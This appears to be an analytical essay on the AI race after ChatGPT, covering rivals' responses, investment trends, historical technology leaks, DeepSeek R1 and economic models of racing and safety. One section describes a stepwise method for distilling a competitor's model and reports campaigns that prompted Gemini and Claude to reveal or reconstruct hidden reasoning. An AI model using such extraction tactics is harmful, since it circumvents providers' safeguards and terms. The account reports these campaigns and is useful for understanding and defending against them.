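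Google's search business brought in $149 billion a year, so even a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of that meant an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year. A chatbot of its own would also threaten this income, because a single direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Five days after ChatGPT's launch, Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution*, still thought that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had little to gain from rushing. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, gave an explanation that fits these figures well. She told The Washington Post, in the report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that Google had previously lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation but might now see a threat to its core business.

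Holding back a product also deprives a company of user data. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google to found Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used user feedback to improve his chatbots. Google couldn't collect feedback on that scale from a system it kept largely to itself.

Few investors could judge a language model from a research paper, and GPT-3 had been on sale for more than two years without setting off a rush to invest. ChatGPT's user count was much easier for them to understand.

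### The responses, in order

The table separates what each company already had from what it did after the launch.

| Date | Response | Already in hand | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google declares a "code red" | LaMDA, image and video tools | Faster reviews, plans for a chatbot in search |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion in OpenAI | A partnership dating from 2019 | The money |
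| 6 February | Google announces Bard | LaMDA | The public product |
| 6–7 February | Baidu announces Ernie Bot | The Ernie family of models | The chatbot |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches its new Bing | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Its use in a search engine |
| 24 February | Meta releases Llama | Research and earlier open models | The models themselves |
| 27 February | Meta reorganises its AI work | Several generative AI teams | One product group |
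| 14 March | Anthropic releases Claude | A chatbot it had held back in 2022 | The commercial service |
| July | Elon Musk announces xAI | Nothing | The whole company |

Google's "code red" brought its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back for several meetings about its AI strategy. According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, the company meant to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Some of these products were well advanced, and less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a panel of senior executives had reviewed plans for those Google expected to show at its May conference. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that Bard ran on LaMDA. Pichai asked every employee to help test Bard, and Google opened it to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March.

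Microsoft's response drew even more heavily on existing work. It confirmed in March that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. Press reports also placed the two companies in advanced talks about a further investment in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, so the launch did not start the negotiation, though it may have increased the amount or sped up the deal.

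In China, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, cited ChatGPT at an internal meeting in December as a technology the company could use to overtake its rivals. Baidu announced Ernie Bot a few hours after Google announced Bard, and its shares rose by 15.6%, according to Gordon (2023), in *Alphabet will enlist 'every Googler' to test its ChatGPT competitor*. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but people there found ways to use it. Chinese companies could therefore see the demand for such a product in their own market without having to compete with ChatGPT. Alibaba launched a chatbot in April, and new companies followed, including Baichuan and DeepSeek. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 large models built by the end of March 2024, 19 of them by Chinese organisations.

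Meta trained its first Llama models between December 2022 and February 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, although the research behind them was older. Meta had also let others download its models before the launch, including OPT-175B. The clearest change was in the company's priorities. Mark Zuckerberg had renamed the company after the metaverse, a planned virtual world, but within a year of ChatGPT's launch he was talking much less about the metaverse and much more about generative AI, which produces text, images and other material.

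Musk's xAI is the best example of a rival that started from nothing. Nineteen months after he announced the company, it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 22 times as many as GPT-4. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, however, and hardly needed ChatGPT as evidence that language models worked.

### Shorter reviews

Some companies gained time by checking their products less. Google created a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who assess whether its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. According to the New York Times report, as reprinted in Khaleej Times, Google would also look for ways to let teams developing AI conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search chatbot, but for other products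 the company would try to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation, not necessarily prevent them.

At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up approvals. Staff had to answer questions about possible risks before launching a product or publishing research, and some projects also went through public relations and legal compliance. Both companies said in January 2023 that safety still mattered to them. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the priority was to make the right decisions.

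Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, expected companies to sideline internal critics more and more as they tried to catch up with OpenAI. But Gebru thought the people warning of harm had never had any power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

Google's next few products had obvious faults. Bard's first public example contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Mollman (2023) describes employees questioning Pichai after a demonstration that month which they found demoralising. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that Google's Gemini model later produced historically inaccurate pictures, and that its AI summaries in search recommended eating glue and rocks. A slower review might have caught these errors, though Galactica had passed Meta's reviews before the rush began.

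Shortening a review lets a company release a model sooner but doesn't improve the model. If Google's technology already matched OpenAI's, OpenAI's lead in November 2022 was mostly in released products, and Google's managers could narrow it just by accepting more risk.

### How much money followed

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. A summary on Stanford HAI's website puts it at nearly nine times the 2022 amount and about 30 times that of 2019. Stanford HAI calls this increase the "ChatGPT effect". The *AI Index Report 2026* gives $170.9 billion for 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure.

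The table also shows total corporate investment in AI, which also includes mergers and share sales, and the number of generative AI companies that received funding for the first time. The company counts up to 2023 come from Cognitive World's *The 2024 AI Index Report*. The generative AI amounts for 2019, 2022 and 2024 are approximate because they are calculated from the growth rates, and later editions of the index revise earlier years.

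| Year | All corporate AI investment ($bn) | Private investment in generative AI ($bn) | Newly funded generative AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103 | about 0.8 | 31 |
| 2021 | 361 | – | – |
| 2022 | 253 | about 3 | 56 |
| 2023 | 201 | 25.2 | 99 |
| 2024 | 253 | under 57 | – |
| 2025 | 582 | 170.9 | 311 |

Total investment in AI fell in 2023, the year of the supposed rush. Investors were moving money into generative AI from other kinds of AI, and the total didn't pass its 2021 peak until 2025. Single deals also strongly affect the 2023 figure for generative AI, since Microsoft's $10 billion deal alone would make up two-fifths of it.

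The large technology companies took longer to raise their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment such as data centres and chips. Alphabet's annual reports show capital spending of $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024, so it barely rose in the year after the company's "code red". Alphabet also cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023. It first responded by directing its existing staff and machines towards AI.

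Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from a combined $162 billion in 2022 to $448 billion in 2025, according to Paasa (2026), an investment blog. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, based on the companies' filings, also puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars. Epoch AI calculates that spending grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The filings don't separate AI from other spending, but the companies attribute the growth mainly to AI.

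Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. According to S&P Global (2026), the five companies' share of all capital spending by the large American companies in the S&P 500 index rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025.

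The companies' spending in 2026 is hard to credit to ChatGPT's launch four years earlier, because managers can now see the demand in their own accounts. In October 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had more demand than it could supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Amazon kept building even though its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had fallen to minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

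The number of large models shows a less dramatic change than the money does. Rahman and colleagues counted 42 released in 2023, twice as many as in 2022. But they give the number for 2020 as two in one place and eleven in another. If it was two, the annual number had been more than tripling before ChatGPT and growth slowed afterwards, but if it was eleven, growth sped up. Two fits better with their account of which models existed at the time. In either case, many of the models released in early 2023 must have been under way before ChatGPT's launch.

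### Would the money have come anyway?

Spending on the largest models was rising fast long before ChatGPT. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most demanding training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The computing used in training grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and Epoch AI found that the trend it had measured in 2022 still held. Grok-3 also fits the trend, since it came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much computing, a fivefold increase each year. If ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the leading edge of AI, training computing should have started growing faster than before.

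But the trend may have needed ChatGPT to continue. A training run that cost $40 million in 2023 would cost about $550 million in 2026 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year. A laboratory can raise $40 million from people who are merely curious, but raising $550 million without customers is much harder, especially in a poor market. Technology shares were falling when ChatGPT appeared, and total corporate investment in AI had dropped by 30% in 2022. Purchases of AI chips also suggest a real surge. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity companies added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a new Nvidia chip.

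If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year. GPT-4 might have revealed the demand sooner. It came out 104 days after ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023, so if it would have caused the same excitement by itself, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by about three and a half months. But GPT-3, which was sold mainly to programmers, had caused no such rush, so people may have needed a free chatbot they could try for themselves. Several groups were close to offering one. Anthropic had Claude, and Google had LaMDA. Top researchers had also left Google before ChatGPT's launch to found companies around language models, including Cohere, Adept and Inflection AI.

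Pichai's estimate is shorter. "In a different world," he said in the same 2025 interview, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If he meant a few months after November 2022, Google would have launched at about the time it opened Bard to the public, and the alarm saved almost no time. If he meant a few months after Bard, it saved those months. He has an obvious interest in saying that Google was close. Lemoine's account of a planned release by the end of 2022 supports him, but in the same account Google had already missed one date, and without a rival it could have kept missing them.

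When spending is growing this fast, even a short delay can greatly change the total for a year. If the same growth in capital spending had started 104 days later, the five companies would have spent about $384 billion in 2025 instead of $448 billion. If it had started a year later, they would have spent about $260 billion. So ChatGPT may have hastened AI by only a few months and still caused tens of billions of dollars of extra investment in a single year.

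Without ChatGPT, the investment would most plausibly have come three months to a year later. Two years seems too long, since GPT-4, LaMDA and Claude all existed by November 2022. ChatGPT probably had a smaller effect on the timing of the first rival chatbots, and may have had almost none on the timing of the new Bing. The effect on a company such as xAI is harder to estimate, because Musk might have founded it a year later or never.

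### OpenAI's own "code red"

Three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI was the company worried about a rival. Google's Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025. In November Google released Gemini 3, which had strong results on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and built it into search on the first day. On 1 December Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" and that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT".

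The alarm offered no new evidence that such a model was feasible and very little that people wanted one, because OpenAI already had a comparable model and reported 800 million weekly users. Altman was responding to competition, and he used the alarm to change what people worked on. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) notes that advertising was one of several sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. In the formula for the lead, the shift in work raised *k* for the chatbot by lowering it for other projects.

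Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must have trained most of that model before the memo, just as Google had built LaMDA before its own "code red". The delay to advertising was short, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

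## What the success itself gives away

Rival engineers learned little from ChatGPT about how to build a chatbot, because the leading companies had already built their own. Other successes reveal more technical information. Customers can take a new machine apart, scientists can collect dust from a bomb test, and the leader may announce which technique worked.

If rivals gain mostly from leaked methods, a leader can show its success and still protect much of its lead by keeping the details of its methods secret, but this secrecy does little if rivals gain mostly from learning that the leader succeeded.

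### How quickly methods leak in ordinary industry

The economist Edwin Mansfield tried to measure these leaks in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American manufacturers. Rivals typically knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months of the decision. They typically knew in detail how the product or process worked within about a year of its development. The information travelled through suppliers, customers, conferences, patent applications and employees who changed jobs. Rivals also bought the products and took them apart.

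Copying a product can be expensive even when rivals know how it works. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long. In roughly one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work. Rivals still imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

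For a rival that starts from nothing and works at the innovator's pace, taking 70% as long corresponds to *s* = 0.3 in the formula for the lead, so a 48-month project would take about 34 months. That saving reflects everything the imitator gained by coming second, including the knowledge that the product worked and would sell, so leaked methods account for only part of it.

### The fallout from the first hydrogen bomb

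On 1 November 1952 the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, in the Marshall Islands. It used an idea that the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out in early 1951. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on a similar idea on 22 November 1955. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argued in *The H-Bomb* that Soviet scientists may have inferred the idea from Mike's fallout.

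They first argued that it could not have come from Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had described the plutonium bomb. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical work during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history that every important point of the 1946 hydrogen bomb programme had turned out to be wrong. A Soviet team following Fuchs's information would have failed in the same way.

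Mike, however, had scattered debris through the atmosphere whose composition reflected what had happened inside the bomb. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent scientists could have worked out the central idea from this debris. He also thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to study it and then design and build their own bomb.

Some American advisers had worried about this before the test. Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone it, and later testified that he was sure it had helped the Soviets. He had chaired a panel that reviewed the debris from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and learned a good deal about how that bomb was made. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, also expected the Soviets to get "a lot of information" out of the American test.

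Bethe also said British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had given them. If his account is right, fallout revealed the method to at least one country. But Bethe said he couldn't prove it had done so for the Soviet Union, and Hirsch and Mathews conceded that nobody knew whether the Soviets had used the information. A three-year gap is also consistent with a Soviet team finding the idea by itself.

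The article got "mixed reviews", according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) replied that the clue Hirsch and Mathews had pointed to would not by itself have led a competent scientist to the idea. A Soviet physics journal translated the article in May 1991, hoping that the country's own weapon designers would respond. After some secrecy rules had been lifted, the journal published *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). Khariton had been the chief designer at Sarov.

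### What Soviet scientists did with the debris

Soviet scientists did try to collect Mike's fallout. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague, Viktor Davidenko, gathered boxes of fresh snow after the test, hoping to find traces. A chemist then absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

In a top-secret laboratory report, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) described a study of radioactive dust from March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive one in the Soviet Union. The only sample they mentioned from the 1952 test was a small one collected in March 1953, about four months after the explosion. It had about a hundredth of the radioactivity they thought a thorough analysis required, although a simpler analysis could be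 done with less.

The 1954 study covered a new series of American tests. Aircraft with filters flew about 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China but caught far less material than the scientists had expected. The laboratory concluded that three of the American explosions had been thermonuclear, releasing energy from fusion as well as fission. It also judged them similar to the bomb the Soviet Union had tested in August 1953, which had not used the Teller–Ulam idea. So even with better samples than they had from Mike, the analysts apparently did not recognise what was distinctive about the American design.

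The news of the tests had a clearer effect than the dust. *The Race Accelerates*, an account by Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the 1955 bomb, quotes an order that Beria sent a month after Mike. Beria told Kurchatov that the Soviet hydrogen bomb was of "paramount importance" and that the scientists must make every effort to finish it. Beria believed that the Americans had tested a device of the same type, so his order added urgency to the existing Soviet design but did not point the scientists towards the American one.

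By early 1954 Soviet scientists had abandoned one of their two main approaches, and the other was proving hard to extend to much larger explosions. They had been considering a third since before Mike, but they expected enormous difficulties and had little enthusiasm for it. Then they heard that the Americans had carried out a very powerful test on 1 March. Goncharov writes that it was now clear that an effective method existed and that it could not be either of the first two, so "the only thing left" was the third. They found the missing idea in March and April.

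Like the rival with four possible routes in the earlier example, the Soviet scientists needed their own failures to interpret the news. A country that had just started work would have learned much less from the same explosion.

Goncharov doesn't mention fallout in his account of the discovery, and the timing makes it unlikely that fallout contributed. Soviet flights detected no increase in radioactivity until after 20 March, and the laboratory analysed its samples about three weeks after each explosion. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, found nothing in the declassified Soviet papers suggesting insight into American designs. Even after finding their own solution, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services would probably have claimed the credit if they could,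 to discredit Sakharov, who later became a dissident.

Veterans of a weapons programme have reason to play down what they owed to a rival, and the released papers are incomplete. But the scientists who misjudged the American bombs when writing in secret in 1955 had no such motive. The 1952 test, Mike, probably exposed part of the method to anyone who could collect and interpret enough of the debris. The United States could do that with Soviet tests, but the Soviet Union apparently could not do it with Mike.

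### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI had more control over what it revealed in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% on average.

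The announcement also revealed OpenAI's general approach, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Two graphs showed scores rising steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning on each question. Rivals could therefore expect better results from putting more resources into the approach.

OpenAI did not disclose the training data, how it awarded rewards or how much computing it used. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full reasoning, though it published several complete examples in the announcement.

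DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1 appeared, and released R1 on 20 January 2025. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, credits OpenAI as the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning, but says that how to do this effectively was still an open question.

DeepSeek's method was fairly simple. It gave V3, a large model it had already built, problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made several attempts at each, and training made the better attempts more likely. Training rewarded only correct final answers and the required format, and nobody showed the model how to reason. This experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME. But its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself the team added a few thousand worked examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8%, against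 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

The paper also lists two methods that had failed for DeepSeek. One graded each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through a branching tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had suspected that o1 relied on something similar. DeepSeek would not have needed to try them if OpenAI's announcement had fully explained how to build o1. DeepSeek also used its own training algorithm, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1.

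OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He had little to gain by saying so, which makes his statement better evidence than DeepSeek's own account. It suggests that DeepSeek learned which direction to take from OpenAI's display of o1, but still had to do most of the engineering itself. DeepSeek then revealed far more than OpenAI had, publishing its method in detail and letting anyone download the model.

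### The American reaction to R1

Investors reacted a week later. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any American company up to then. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Much of the alarm concerned cost, because DeepSeek had estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure, which excluded earlier research and experiments, a month before the crash.

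President Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Altman called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 came out that it was about two weeks away. R1's influence was clearer in February, when OpenAI began showing users a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning and Altman credited R1 with changing the company's mind.

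Amodei was less impressed by R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that it essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1, and that several companies could do the same if they started with a strong enough model. He thought V3 was the more important engineering achievement. By his account, a company that already had a model as good as V3 had little left to learn from seeing o1.

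### How distillation works

Some American officials and companies had a different explanation for DeepSeek's progress. They suspected distillation, which lets a developer copy part of a model's ability without learning how its maker trained it. A typical effort has four steps:

1. The copier prepares a large number of questions in the area it wants to improve, such as programming or mathematics.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and records the answers, including any reasoning it can see.
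3. It discards poor answers, for instance by running the code or checking the mathematics.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers when given the same questions.

The copier may then repeat the process on the questions the student still gets wrong. Developers also do this openly with their own models to make small ones that are cheap to run. Copying a competitor's model this way usually breaks the terms of service.

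DeepSeek's R1 paper measures how much distillation can save. The team used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to train smaller models made by other companies. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, scored 72.6% on the AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, scored only 47%. Distillation was cheaper and more effective, but somebody first had to build a teacher as good as R1.

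Hiding a model's reasoning makes this harder, because the student model gets only the answer and not the steps that led to it. o1 is also an unlikely source for most of R1's reasoning ability, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers and R1-Zero learned from whether its own attempts were correct. The suspicion is more plausible for V3, the model DeepSeek started from.

### The accusations and the replies

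In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the evidence "substantial". Neither published the evidence. In April a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation.

DeepSeek replied that September, when *Nature* published a reviewed version of the R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. If it did, some of OpenAI's method leaked without a secret campaign, because ChatGPT's users had been posting its answers online for two years.

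The companies gave more detail in 2026. In February OpenAI told the same House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

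| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. That would partly get around the practice of hiding the original reasoning. The three companies did not respond to reporters' requests for comment at the time.

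In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He acknowledged in his memo that the resulting models did not fully match the originals' performance, though they could look comparable on selected tests. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much ability a rival gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models, and too few to explain much of a frontier model. MiniMax's 13 million would be about 16 times the number of those examples, enough to matter if the answers were good.

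Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The manufacturers in Mansfield's survey usually had about a year before rivals understood a new product in detail. A company that sells access to its model may have a day before rivals start collecting the model's answers, although they still have to train a model on them.

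## When a rival speeds up and when it gives up

A company that starts copying a new model within a day of its release still thinks it can catch up. But a rival can also see the leader's success and decide the race is no longer worth the money. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*, and their standard models of research races predict it. If rivals usually react this way, a leader that shows its success lengthens its lead.

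### Why a distant follower drops out

Suppose a rival must spend another 20 to stay in a race, and the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. The rival can't see how the leader is doing and puts its own chance of winning at 40%. It expects to gain 20 (0.4 × 100 − 20), so it stays. Then the leader shows a working prototype, and the rival realises its chance is only 10%. It now expects to lose 10, so it drops out.

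Only the money still to be spent matters here. A rival with just 8 left to pay would carry on at 10%, because it would still expect to gain 2.

The economists Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole published an influential model of such races in 1983. In its most extreme version, two firms see each other's progress at once and the follower has no way to jump ahead. Even a tiny head start then settles the race. The leader can match anything the follower does, so the follower quits immediately rather than spend money and still lose. The follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of overtaking, for instance because the leader is slow to notice its progress or because one discovery could put it ahead. In that case the firms compete hardest when they are nearly level.

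Christopher Harris and John Vickers added luck in 1987. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and harder still as the gap narrows, according to *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019). This is because extra effort raises a firm's chance of winning most when the result is in doubt. If the prize is worth 100, spending another 5 is worth 10 to a firm whose chance rises from 40% to 50%, but only 2 to a firm that is far behind and whose chance rises from 10% to 12%.

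Some evidence from ordinary industry supports this. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reported in 2005 that competition encouraged innovation among firms that were neck and neck and discouraged it among laggards. But theoretical results differ. Bimpikis and colleagues also cite a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner, in which firms invest most when they are far ahead, to secure their lead, or far behind, to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

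### When second place pays

The follower in the example quits because the loser gets nothing. If finishing second were worth 30, a follower with a 10% chance of winning would expect 10 from first place and 27 from second (0.9 × 30). After paying 20, it would still expect a gain of 17, so it would stay. Any second prize above about 11 would keep it in the race, provided it is sure to finish.

Fear can have the same effect. Suppose second place brings no prize, but a country without the new weapon will lose 50 to a rival that has it. The follower would lose 50 by quitting but only 10 on average by staying, because it would eventually have the weapon even if it finished second. It therefore stays in the race even though it expects a loss.

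Put together, a follower that is sure to finish should stay if

*pV*₁ + (1 − *p*)*V*₂ + *L* > *C*,

where *p* is its chance of coming first, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values of first and second place, *L* is the harm it avoids by having the technology at all, and *C* is the cost it has yet to pay.

By the time of a display like Hiroshima, the leader has already finished, so *p* is zero. Everything the Soviet Union spent on its first bomb after August 1945 went toward coming second. It was years behind and had just lost tens of millions of people, so a model with a single prize would predict that it would give up. It sped up because the second country to get the bomb gains most of what the first one has, including safety from being threatened with it.

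AI companies may also be in a race with more than one prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development might have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. Latecomers can also free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its experience with the market and regulators, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. But Askell and colleagues also cite work suggesting that perpetual races tend to end in a lasting monopoly for the leader, which would make second place worth less over time.

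*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no finish line either. Each firm's profit at any moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In the equilibrium where the firms show restraint, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and the leader is the one that pauses. However, development costs nothing directly in that model, so a follower can't save money by quitting, which would be the most obvious reason to give up.

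### News that does both

A rival can learn from a milestone both that the project is feasible and that somebody else is winning. Choi's "why not me?" describes the first effect, and the models above describe the second. Which effect is stronger depends on what the rival believed before the milestone.

Suppose the prize is the original 100, second place gets nothing and competing costs 20. A doubtful rival sees a 60% chance that the project is feasible and, if it is, a 40% chance of winning. Its overall chance is 24%, so it expects to gain 4. A confident rival is sure the project is feasible, so its chance is the full 40% and it expects to gain 20. The leader then reaches a milestone that proves the project feasible but cuts everyone else's chance of winning to 30%. Both rivals now expect to gain 10. The same news has made the doubtful rival keener and the confident one less keen. If the milestone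 had cut their chances to 10%, both would have quit.

Bimpikis and colleagues build both effects into a contest with two stages. Nobody knows at first whether anyone can complete stage A. Once somebody has, stage B is certain to be possible and only takes time. They call the two results of a rival's progress the *encouragement effect* and the *competition effect*. After the leader finishes stage A, the follower keeps working only if the final prize is at least

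(*c*/*μ*) × (1 + (2*μ* + *r*)/*λ*).

Here *c* is the cost of working for a year, *λ* and *μ* are the yearly rates at which a working team completes stages A and B, and *r* is the discount rate. The leader needs a prize of only *c*/*μ* to continue. Suppose stage A takes a year on average and stage B two years (*λ* = 1, *μ* = 0.5), and ignore discounting. The leader then needs a prize worth two years of spending, while the follower needs one worth four. If the prize is worth three, the leader's milestone drives the follower out even though it removes all doubt about feasibility.

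A firm that can choose whether to reveal a milestone should do so when the competition effect is stronger. According to the summary in Ding's (2026) *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress makes a rival stop its research, and Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) find that firms disclose milestones when the deterrent effect outweighs the effect of showing that the work is feasible. An earlier version of Kocourek and Kováč's paper, Kocourek's (2021) *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't already revealed one and research is costly. The cost condition makes sense because a rival saves nothing by stopping research that is free.

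These results imply that when leaders choose displays for their effect on rivals, those displays should tend to discourage the rivals. But the American government bombed Hiroshima to end a war, and OpenAI released ChatGPT for people to use. Neither chose its moment because a rival looked ready to quit, so there is no reason to expect these displays to discourage rivals too.

In Ding's model, news of the leader's progress makes catching up more valuable if that progress leaves the rival a commercial opening, and the rival may then accelerate. If the lead is insurmountable, the same news discourages the rival.

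### What known progress does to safety

A rival that stays in the race can save time by taking less care. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that trade safety for speed while building a dangerous technology. Each team has some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its safety level is the chance that the technology works without a disaster.

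Suppose two teams hate losing as much as they fear disaster, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader has 0.9 and the follower 0.8, the follower cuts its safety to zero in the hope of winning. The leader can then keep its safety at only 0.1 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the follower had only 0.3, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40%. Two teams that learn they are close therefore have a strong reason to neglect safety. Armstrong and his co-authors found that when teams are hostile enough, the danger rises as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

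Their model assumes that even the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) relaxed this assumption by adding luck, so that a small lead only improves a team's odds. Teams that learn they are close still cut corners. But teams that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would do little for their chances. In this model, such discouragement hurts the follower's chances but makes everyone safer. When small leads decide the race, the first effect is stronger, and making the teams' positions public is more dangerous than leaving each team to guess. When luck matters more, the second effect is stronger, and making them public is often safer.

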